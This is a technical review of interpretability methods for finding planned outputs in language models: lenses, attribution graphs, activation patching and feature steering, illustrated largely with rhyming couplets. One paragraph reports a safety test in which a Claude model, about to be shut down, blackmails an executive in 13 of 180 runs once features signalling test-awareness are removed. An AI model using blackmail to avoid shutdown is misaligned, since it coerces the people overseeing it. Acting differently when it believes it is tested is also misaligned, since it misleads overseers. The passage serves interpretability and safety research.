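A transformer multiplies its final vector by a matrix U to get a score for every token. The **logit lens** applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

where norm is the network's usual rescaling before the output. This assumes that a direction that means "rabbit" in the last layer means the same thing earlier on, which is roughly true in late layers and much less so in early ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question with "Mars" as an unstated middle step, it showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" lower down.

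The **tuned lens** corrects for this by training a separate map for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Ah + b))

A and b are trained so that the tuned lens's output matches the network's final prediction of the next token. This makes the lens good at showing how early the network settles on that token, but poor at finding plans for later ones. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it at the line breaks of couplets, it recovered almost none of the planned rhymes. In early layers, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input, so a word it reads out from those layers may reflect only what is common in text.

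A word that looks planned in either lens's output may be the next token or a word repeated from the prompt. A researcher can change the cue and check that the lens's output changes with it, then remove the word's direction from the activation and see whether the outcome changes. Unreadable output from an early layer is not evidence that the network has no plan.

### Letting the network describe an activation

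A second approach uses the network itself as the decoder. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another prompt, written so that the network's output describes what the activation represents. The second prompt might list pairs of identical words, with the activation in place of the last word. The trained prompt that Pal and colleagues used to read out future tokens works in much the same way.

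In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole paragraphs. They took the activation at the break between two paragraphs, inserted it into a nearly empty prompt, and had the network generate text. They also trained maps from the activation to the vectors of a text-embedding model, whose decoder turns them back into sentences. In small models, they recovered information equivalent to at least five tokens of the upcoming text.

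Gurnee and colleagues point out that free-text methods can express phrases and relationships that a list of single words cannot, but they take more compute and can produce text that has no basis in the activation. If a document is about volcanoes, the activation at a paragraph break probably contains that topic, and the decoder can use it to write a plausible paragraph about lava. If the real next paragraph is also about lava, the match may show only that the topic was available. A fair baseline is a paragraph written from the topic alone. If the decoded text correctly predicts a detail that the baseline misses, such as a turn to Iceland, the researcher can patch the activation into another document and see whether the next paragraph also turns to Iceland.

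### Features and attribution graphs

Transcoder features also need no list of outcomes. For an input x to a feed-forward block, a transcoder computes

a = max(0, Ex + b)

feed-forward output ≈ Da + c

where each entry of a is the activity of one feature. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers name a feature afterwards, from the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes.

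An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another on a single prompt. The procedure is as follows:

1. Replace each feed-forward block with its transcoder, and add whatever the transcoder got wrong as an error term. The substitute now gives the network's own output on this prompt.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from each earlier one, and the scaling factors in the normalisation. The path from one feature to the next is then linear.
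3. Calculate the direct effect of each feature s on each later feature t as aₛ(eₜ · Mdₛ), where dₛ is the direction that s writes, eₜ is the direction that t reads, and M is the frozen path between them.
4. Work backwards from the output token and discard the features and links that contribute little.

If the model planned the couplet, the graph should contain a path from the cue to a rhyme-word feature at the line break, and from there to words in the second line.

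Because step 2 freezes attention, the graph doesn't explain why the network attended where it did. If a network attends to the first line when the rhyme is due, the graph will show information about the sound reaching the last word, but not why the network attended to that line. A plan that the transcoder fails to reconstruct is hidden in the error terms, whose causes the graph doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

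A graph can also suggest a plan that isn't there. A feature labelled "rabbit" may respond to carrots and to small animals in general, or the substitute network may compute the output differently from the original. To check, researchers can suppress or boost the feature in the original network and let attention change in response, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit".

### The Jacobian lens

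Gurnee and colleagues introduced the **Jacobian lens** in July 2026. It scores each word by how strongly an activation pushes the network towards saying it, now or later, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and this one records how each number in the final layer's vector would respond to a small change in each number of an earlier activation. The method has three steps:

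1. Run the network on ordinary text. For each layer and position t, compute the derivatives of the final-layer vectors at t and at every later position t′ with respect to the activation at t.
2. Average these derivatives over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix per layer:

   J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), where t′ ≥ t

3. To read a new activation h, rank all the tokens by their scores in

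   softmax(U norm(Jh))

If J were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Each row of UJ is the **lens vector** for one token, a direction that tends to make the network output that token. Averaging helps separate this general tendency from how the network uses the concept in a particular prompt, which derivatives from a single prompt would mix together. Ten passages were already enough to beat the other two lenses at finding unstated concepts.

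The average covers all later positions, so a high score does not show when the network will output the word, or whether it will at all. In Sonnet 4.5, readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and became next-token predictions in the last few, so a search for plans should focus on the layers in between.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the network to compute an unstated concept that the researchers already knew. One set consisted of couplets, with the lenses applied at the line break. The Jacobian lens recovered more of the concepts than the other two on all six sets, and it beat the logit lens by a large margin on couplets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers consider an advantage.

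They then tested whether the network uses what the lens finds, by exchanging two words within an activation. If the columns of V are the lens vectors for the two words, the change is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the amount of each word in the activation, and swap exchanges the two amounts. Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

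For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the animal seems to have been a separate step, and the "spider" vector probably did not work only because it contained some of the answer "8".

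In another experiment, the prompt described a series of choices ending in A, said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but the lens mainly showed the one the model went on to follow. Swapping the strategies reversed the model's choice in both directions.

The evidence on planned rhymes is more limited. Given "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". By construction, a lens vector promotes its word, so the appearance of "light" is weak evidence of a plan. The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence because the swap involved neither word.

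However, this is a single couplet, and because the researchers made the swap at every position, it does not show that the representation at the start of the line was the one that mattered. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, says that the whole line changes, but in the published example only the last two words do. A stronger test would be to make the swap only at the line break, in many couplets, and count how often the earlier words change to suit the new rhyme.

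### Lens readings that can mislead

A later word can be read out early even if the network has not planned it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals. After the first few items, nearly all 80 ranked among the top 25 tokens in at least one of the middle layers, including words the list had not yet reached. The model was reading someone else's list, so these words reflected the category and not a plan to write them. With a couplet, researchers can check whether other suitable rhymes rank as high as the one the network eventually writes. If they do, the reading may show only a set of candidates.

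The lens can also show an option that the model does not take. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down. Just before the model replied, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", yet the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 responses. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested the model had recognised the test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. "Leverage" and "threatening" were relevant to a possible action, but a reader cannot tell from such words alone whether the model has noticed a threat or intends to make one.

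Some content that can be read from a model's activations plays no part in the task it is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named French as the language and chose a French author when asked for a famous one, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Before the swap, "Spanish" was about equally readable in all of these tasks. A swap can reveal this kind of false positive, provided the researcher scores the behaviour that the plan is supposed to control.

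The lens can also miss information that the model seems to use. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but character counts appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Questions can therefore make information appear in the lens that is missing during ordinary writing, so asking a model about its plan may change the reading a researcher wants to interpret. The lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so a plan that needs a phrase to describe it may appear as scattered words or not at all.

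*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested the lens independently on open models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B. It paired each passage with several instructions, only some of which required the model to work out the passage's language. The language ranked higher in the lens when the task needed it. But even when the task did not need it, a linear probe identified the language with 58% accuracy, compared with at most 9% for shuffled labels. A low lens score is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent.

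Mazaheri also found that the choice of score can change the conclusion. The strongest effect appeared at layer 26 with a percentile rank but at layer 41 with a logarithmic rank. In a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, a percentile rank barely distinguishes first place from 25th. Printing the name of the language in only one of two compared prompts inflated the main effect by 26%. For the same reason, a study of couplets should include the candidate rhyme in both prompts or in neither.

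The strongest evidence against using the lens score to measure planning is that three components of the network changed the score by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

### Measuring how far ahead without naming the outcome

All of these tools try to recover what the plan is. *Internal Planning in Language Models* describes a way to estimate how far ahead a network looks without decoding the content at all. The researchers measured whether its activations before writing share information with its activations at later steps:

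1. Train an autoencoder to compress all the activations on the prompt, except those in the last layer, into one of 256 codes, and to rebuild them from the code.
2. Train another to compress the last-layer activation at a single later position into one of 64 codes.
3. Run the network on many prompts and count how often each early code a occurs with each later code b.
4. Calculate the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

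   I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

5. Repeat this for each distance into the future, and divide by the largest value.

The codes have no human-readable meaning. To validate them, the researchers built cases with known amounts of shared information, and the estimates ranked these cases correctly at every codebook size they tried.

They applied the method to small transformers with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information ten tokens later was about a fifth of its value for the next token. A larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid decline.

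The second task was path-finding on graphs, much like Bachmann and Nagarajan's. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the early activations shared more information with the step that produced the second node than with the step that produced the first, so the information did not fade steadily. The paper suggests that the network may work backwards from the goal.

To look for unused alternatives, the researchers gave every graph two correct paths and at least one decoy that did not reach the goal. They took the cases the network solved and compared the information its early activations shared with the correct path it did not choose and with a decoy. A ratio above 1 means more information about the alternative:

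| Intermediate nodes | Training objective | Alternative-to-decoy ratio | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 2 | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 4 | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 4 | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The paper concludes that the networks keep information about correct paths they do not take. At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The goal has only two connections, and both belong to correct paths. A network that detected which nodes appear next to the goal in the list would hold information about both paths without having traced either. The same shortcut could explain why the second node was easier to anticipate than the first.

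The 60% score is also unimpressive. The longer task has two correct routes and one decoy, so a network that picked one of the three at random and followed it without error would succeed about two-thirds of the time. The network trained on several tokens scored higher than two-thirds, so its result is stronger evidence of looking ahead.

Early and late activations may share information only because both depend on the prompt, so the paper uses mutual information to compare cases, not to measure planning directly. A researcher could check for this by compressing the raw prompt in the same way and seeing whether its codes predict the later steps equally well. To test whether an alternative path is more than a by-product, they could suppress the chosen path and check whether the network switches to the other correct path more often than to a decoy.

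The compression can also hide a plan. On the shorter paths, it reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to a single code of at most 8 bits, and the reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. If the information falls to zero at some distance, the researcher should try a larger codebook before concluding that the network plans no further ahead.

More codes require more data, because chance pairings inflate the estimate. For K₁ early codes, K₂ later codes and N prompts, the inflation is approximately

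(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The paper gives this bias a minus sign, apparently by mistake. With 256 and 64 codes, the bias is about 1.2 bits for 10,000 prompts but 0.01 bits for a million. Shuffling the later codes among prompts checks for this bias directly, since any information that remains is due to chance.

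## Patching activations between runs

Unlike a probe or a lens, patching tests whether an activation can change what the network writes. With couplets, a full experiment has six steps:

1. Write two first lines that differ only in the last word, so that they call for different rhymes. One is the donor prompt and the other is the recipient.
2. Check that the network usually completes each of them with a suitable rhyme.
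3. Patch the donor's activation into the recipient run at one layer and position.
4. Let the network write the rest of the second line, and sample many such lines.
5. Count the lines that take the donor's rhyme and the lines that keep the recipient's, and compare both counts with unpatched lines.
6. Repeat this for other layers, positions and prompt pairs.

A programming error at step 3 can invalidate the test. When generating text, most programs store their results for earlier positions and process only the newest token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a patch that changes only the pass over the prompt, because otherwise the program would copy the saved activation onto every new token. In a couplet, this error would insert the donor's activation at each word of the second line, so the test would no longer measure the effect of the activation at the line break.

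### Matching the prompts

A patch can carry over anything that differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the network handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt shows where it represents the language. With two unrelated poems, the recipient might take on the donor's rhyme only because it took on the donor's whole subject.

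*Planning or Improvisation?* describes an experiment on Gemma 2 2B that avoids this. The two prompts were identical for three lines except for the last word of the third, and the network wrote the fourth. The experiment also had three controls in which the patch should not have changed the rhyme:

- **The prompt's own activation.** This had no effect in any of 42 runs.
- **A donor whose third line ended in a rhyming word.** The recipient's rhyme appeared in 114 of 420 lines, compared with 136 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
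- **A position before the changed word.** The activations there are the same in both runs, so the patch should do nothing, and it did nothing. An earlier version of the code had failed this check, which exposed a bug.

Some researchers use noise instead of a second prompt. They add random numbers to the vectors for the key words, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly, and then restore activations from the clean run to see which ones recover the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. The largest effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a second prompt.

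The researchers suspect that noise removes the information and also disrupts the network's normal workings. They tested this with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". GPT-2 small has a few attention heads that copy the right name. (Each attention layer contains several heads, which read from earlier positions independently.) On normal prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the pattern was the same with the names reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention, giving 26% to one name and 21% to the other.

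Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend real prompts wherever possible. Real prompts reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patched activations often diverge from those a network produces by itself.

### Choosing what to replace

For couplets, the obvious positions to test are the cue word, the line break and each word of the second line. Matching positions between models takes some care, because the Qwen3 and Llama 3 tokenizers encode a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma 3's encodes them as two.

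The choice of layer matters because the rest of the recipient run continues as normal. If the patch is in a low layer, attention in higher layers can copy the recipient's rhyme from the cue word again and overwrite the patched value. If the patch is in a high layer, later positions may already have read the old value from lower layers. Patching the activation at every layer avoids both problems but doesn't show where the information forms, so it helps to patch single layers as well.

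Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream and moving to smaller parts, such as single heads or feed-forward blocks, once that shows an effect. If replacing the whole residual stream at the line break does nothing, there is little point in testing each head there. Replacing only some directions within an activation is riskier, because it can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

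Patching several components together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of three, five or ten feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first and attributing a window's result to the whole window.

### Choosing a measure

If the outcome is a single token, the usual measure is the **logit difference**, where a logit is a token's score before softmax:

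LD = logit(donor's outcome) − logit(recipient's outcome)

R = (LD in the patched run − LD in the recipient run) / (LD in the donor run − LD in the recipient run)

R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of switching prompts. Logits suit this purpose because each part of the network adds to the residual stream, and so contributes roughly additively to the logit difference. Probabilities respond less evenly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Zhang and Nanda add that a probability near zero cannot fall much further, which hides any component that makes the outcome less likely.

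The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even if the patch only lowers the logit of the recipient's answer. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reports that replacing the residual stream at a suspected planning site lowered the logit of the network's preferred word by 9.72 but never made the intended rhyme the top prediction. However, counting only top predictions can hide a large effect, since a word whose probability rises from almost nothing to 0.48 may still come second. It is best to report the two words' scores separately.

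For outcomes of several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which concerns models that read numbers off bar charts, adds up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

S(a) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The difference between the S scores of the two answers then takes the place of LD in the formula for R.

This works less well for a planned rhyme, because the words leading up to it are not fixed. If a researcher scores the donor's rhyme at the end of a line that the recipient wrote, the middle of the line will favour the recipient's rhyme, and the score may miss a plan that works by changing the whole line. Letting the network write freely and counting rhymes tests for a plan more directly. But a rhyme rate estimates a probability, so it has the same weakness, and detecting small effects takes many samples. With 1,260 lines per condition, the experiment on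 Gemma 2 2B could detect a redirection rate as low as about 1.4%.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers often call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run (**denoising**) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run (**noising**) tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. Suppose that two heads, A and B, carry the information for a rhyme:

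| How the heads work | Restore head A in the corrupted run | Corrupt head A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | No effect | Rhyme lost |
| Either is enough | Rhyme restored | No effect |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that head A does nothing.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the disagreement. Let Y be the score, a the clean input, a′ the corrupted one, and M the component that the researcher patches:

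denoising effect = Y(a′ with M from a) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a with M from a′)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction is positive if the component needs other components to be effective, and negative if other components can perform the same function. In GPT-2 small, the name-copying head with the largest denoising effect (2.58) had a noising effect of only 0.29.

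Effects do not add up across components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and earlier research identified 26 that take part in choosing the name. Removing those 26 lowered the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. With only the 26 removed, the remaining heads pushed the network towards the wrong name.

Interactions shrink when the two prompts are very similar, which is another reason to match them closely. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, denoising and noising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task where the prompts differed more, the correlation was as low as 0.10 in a larger version of GPT-2.

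With couplets, neither prompt is really corrupted, because each calls for its own rhyme. If the donor's rhyme appears, the donor's activation was sufficient to redirect the line. If the recipient's rhyme disappears, that does not quite show that the original activation was necessary, because the patch added competing information as well as removing the original. A donor line with nothing to rhyme with would test necessity better. If the patch does not change how often either rhyme appears, as in most cases of the animal swap described earlier, the network may still have the same information somewhere else.

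### Following a single path

Replacing a head's output affects everything that later reads it. **Path patching** restricts the change to one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method, which has three stages:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender's output taken from the donor, and hold every other head at its original value. Save what the receiver would now compute.
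3. Run the recipient prompt once more, replace only the receiver with the saved version, and let the rest of the network respond.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to any set of paths. Take a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

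y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output, so the paths can receive different inputs:

y = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

To test whether f₁ depends on the output of f₀, a researcher changes only x₃. If y stays the same, the path from f₀ to f₁ doesn't matter for these inputs.

To judge a claim about which paths matter, they give all the other paths a different input and measure how much the output changes:

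proportion explained = 1 − (average change when only the supposedly unimportant paths get the new input) / (average change when all the paths under study do)

Patching has been used to test a well-known account of how transformers continue repeated text, such as completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name has already appeared. In a two-layer transformer, the simplest version of the account explained 28% of the effect of the two heads responsible, and adding some further paths raised this to 49%. Much of the heads' behaviour therefore remained unexplained even though the right heads had been identified.

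### The study of couplets in fourteen models

Ma and Rui combined probing with patching in six sizes of Qwen3, four of Gemma 3 and four of Llama 3, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They began with linear probes, whose accuracy on general text fell steadily with distance to the predicted token. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. On couplets, probes in the middle and late layers predicted the second line's rhyme much better from the cue word and the line break than from the words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. The network therefore does not seem to carry the information forward at every token. The signal at the line break grew stronger with size in all three families. Taken alone, the probe results suggest that larger models plan their rhymes at the line break.

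The patching experiments used five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions sampled for each. Most of the paired cue words were close in meaning but not in sound, such as "doom" and "dread" or "bliss" and "joy". The prompt also supplied the first few words of the second line. In one example, the recipient's first line ended in "silent doom" and the second began "when suddenly they". When the cue word's activation was replaced with the one from the "dread" prompt, the model continued "heard a creaking bed".

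As controls, they replaced the cue word's activation with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both produced almost no donor rhymes, so the effect depended on the content of the patch.

Replacing the activation at every layer gave these rates of donor rhymes:

| Model | Cue word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
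| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded clearly to a change at the line break. When one layer was replaced at a time, its rate peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval, 48% to 78%). In every other model, the upper end of the interval for the best layer was at most 21%. These models kept relying on the cue word as they wrote, even where probes had found the rhyme at the line break.

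### The handoff around layer 30

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the cue word worked in the early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, a shift that Ma and Rui call a handoff.

This pattern makes sense if attention copies the rhyme from the cue word to the line break at around that layer. Before then, the donor's line break has no rhyme to transfer, and the recipient's line break will still receive the recipient's rhyme. Afterwards, the line break already has a copy of the rhyme, so changing the cue word no longer affects it.

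To find out which heads do the copying, Ma and Rui patched heads at the line break. No single head had a noticeable effect, but replacing five together redirected 46% of lines. This would be expected if several heads carry the same information, because when one is replaced, the others still carry the recipient's rhyme. The measure may also have missed small effects, since a head could make the donor's rhyme somewhat more likely without changing which rhyme the network writes.

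The researchers then used a two-stage form of path patching, adding heads in order of attention weight. The best set had five heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, and patching it redirected 57% of lines. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at layer 33, which redirected 63%. Patching random sets of heads, or a control set chosen in relation to the comma, redirected no lines. Patching feed-forward blocks at the line break also redirected none, which fits the explanation, because only attention can move information between positions.

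The exact number of heads is less certain. Sets of five to nine heads gave rates between 44% and 57%, and the rate was 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. Ma and Rui take the peak at five as a sign of a small, identifiable mechanism. With so few prompts, the difference between 47% and 57% could be noise, and choosing the best of several set sizes slightly inflates the top figure. The interval around the 90% figure extends past 100%.

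### What the patching results leave open

Ma and Rui calculated the intervals for single layers by resampling whole prompt pairs, but they had only five pairs. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, no line changed after a patch at the line break. Resampling five zeros can only give zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and can't show how a sixth pair would behave.

A larger test with steering vectors supports the main contrast. For each of ten rhyme sounds, Ma and Rui calculated the vectors from 100 first lines, and they tested each change of sound on 20 new lines. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 redirected 85% to 95% of lines. Steering at the line break had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where steering at the cue word worked at every layer tested.

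Nobody has explained why Gemma-3-27B is different. Size alone can't be the reason, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is its architecture or its training.

The experiment on Gemma 2 2B adds a null result from a smaller model. Replacing the line break's activation at every layer produced the donor's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference within the range of chance. The patch did affect the text, since 33 lines opened with the donor's cue word, up from 4. The null result agrees with Ma and Rui's results for small models, although studies using other interventions have reached different conclusions about planned rhymes.

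Ma and Rui tested only rhyme, and their measure counts any word with the donor's rhyme. Even in Gemma-3-27B, then, it doesn't show that the network has chosen a word by the line break. The activations there might encode only a sound, with the choice between "bed" and "head" still to come. One could check whether patched lines end in the same word that the network tends to produce from the donor prompt. The prompts also fix the first few words of the second line, so a plan could not have changed those words.

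They are also unsure whether the network uses the line break's activation during ordinary writing, or responds to it only when a researcher inserts something there. Their results partly answer this. Above layer 30, patching the cue word no longer produces the donor's rhyme, even though the line break is untouched in those runs. By then the network seems to get its rhyme from somewhere other than the cue word, and the line break is the obvious candidate. A more direct test would patch the line break with an activation from a sentence that has nothing to rhyme with, and count how often the recipient's own rhyme survives.

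## Suppressing, boosting and steering a predicted outcome

Patching the line break replaces everything the network has stored there, so a change in the rhyme doesn't show which part of the activation was responsible. Researchers can be more selective by changing only a feature that seems to stand for the planned word. If a is the feature's activity and d is the direction it writes, they choose a new activity a′ and add

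(a′ − a)d

to the output of the feed-forward block that the transcoder imitates. They use this in three ways:

| Intervention | Change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | a′ = 0 | Whether the network needs the feature to produce the outcome |
| Boosting | a′ = ka, with k greater than 1 | Whether more of the feature can rescue a failure |
| Replacement | Lower this feature and raise one for another outcome | Whether the feature carries the content of the outcome |

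Ablation can miss a plan that the network stores in several places, and it can cause general damage. Boosting multiplies existing activity, so it has no effect where activity is zero. If boosting corrects a wrong output, that suggests the network had represented the right outcome, but too weakly. Replacement results are the hardest to explain as general damage, because a damaged network is unlikely to produce the particular word the researcher chose. But since the researcher supplied that word, replacement alone can't show that the network had a plan of its own.

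Many researchers set a feature's activation below zero rather than to zero. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) flip its sign, so that a′ = −a. This removes the feature and adds its opposite, which makes it a harsher test than ablation. If the outcome persists at a′ = 0 and disappears only at a′ = −a, the network did not strictly need the feature.

### "Rabbit", "habit" and "green"

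Lindsey and colleagues started from the attribution graph for the last word of the carrot couplet. In the graph, features at "it" activate features for rhyming sounds, which activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. Those features promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

They then tested this account in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by changing features at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from a separate poem, which could make the model end the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". For the experiments on whole lines, they sampled 500 new lines per intervention to estimate how likely each last word was.

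Each feature in the transcoder writes to several later layers. Adding the feature's direction at every one of those layers would count some of its effect twice, because the later feed-forward blocks would also respond to the earlier additions. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a range of layers and holding the feed-forward outputs there at their original values, apart from the intended change. The layers above that range run normally. Within the range, direct effects on other features necessarily agree with the attribution graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

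They also repeated the "green" intervention at different tokens, one at a time. It changed the predicted last word only when applied at the line break. This is good evidence that the "green" feature doesn't just push the network to output "green" as soon as possible, because then the intervention should have worked best immediately before the last word. However, the published sweep covers only one poem.

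To test this more broadly, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With only 25 poems, the margin of error could be as much as 18 percentage points, but few of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" by chance. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word, and the scoring may have been slightly lenient.

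The 70% figure measures how often the model uses an injected word, not how often it plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. As *Planning or Improvisation?* points out, they also don't report how strong the poem interventions were, so it is unclear how far the injected features exceeded their usual activity.

### "An accountant" and "is 1"

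Hanna and Ameisen tested ablation and boosting on many more examples, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For "Someone who handles financial records is", they looked for features that were active at "is" and stood for the expected noun. A feature counted as a planning feature if it met either of two conditions:

- it raised the score of the noun, or of the first part of the noun
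- the noun appeared in at least 5 of the 10 texts that activated the feature most

Neither condition requires the feature to be specific to planning. Hanna and Ameisen say that these features appear simply to represent the word wherever it occurs. Evidence for planning therefore has to come from when the features are active and what they cause.

Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on examples the model had got right and multiplied them by five on examples it had got wrong, so that each intervention could make a visible difference. Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, but both effects appeared almost only when the correct article was "an".

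The attribution graphs showed the same asymmetry. When a model correctly chose "an", a larger share of the total influence on its output passed through the planning features than when it wrongly chose "a". For nouns that take "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The planning features carried only a modest share of the influence in either case, probably because much of the network's computation at this point goes into determining that an article comes next.

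Hanna and Ameisen attribute the asymmetry to how common "a" is. A network that writes "a" by default needs information about the noun only to override that default. If so, the network may represent "baker" in advance without using it to choose the article, and ablating "baker" will not change the article.

The control used the same number of features, chosen at random from those active at the same position. Setting these to zero occasionally harmed performance, but multiplying them by five did not improve it. A stricter control would use features for other nouns. Boosting the features for "artist" on the financial-records prompt should still favour "an", while boosting those for "baker" should favour "a". If both favoured "an", the effect would depend little on the sound of the planned word.

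**Direct and indirect effects.** The result could also have a trivial cause. The direction for "accountant" might happen to resemble the direction that raises the score of "an", in which case boosting it would favour "an" without any further computation. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen at their original values. If Y is the probability of the correct article, then

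total effect = Y(feature changed, others free to respond) − Y(unchanged)

direct effect = Y(feature changed, others frozen) − Y(unchanged)

and the difference between the two is the part that passes through other features. With the others frozen, ablation did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect therefore depends on later features, including ones that specifically promote "a" or "an".

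The "is" or "are" task gave similar results. Both interventions worked when the answer was "is 1" but had little effect when it was "are". Features for the number 1 were also more common than features for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen can't tell whether the networks represent small numbers differently or the transcoders failed to capture the larger ones. The direct effects were also weak, though stronger than for "a" and "an".

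Boosting also helped explain why the medium-sized models often failed. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose the wrong article for an "an" noun, far fewer planning features were active than when they chose correctly. Boosting the few active ones still helped, so these models apparently had the later part of the mechanism but did not always activate the earlier part. The two smallest models had few planning features to boost in any case, while the largest had many even when it was wrong.

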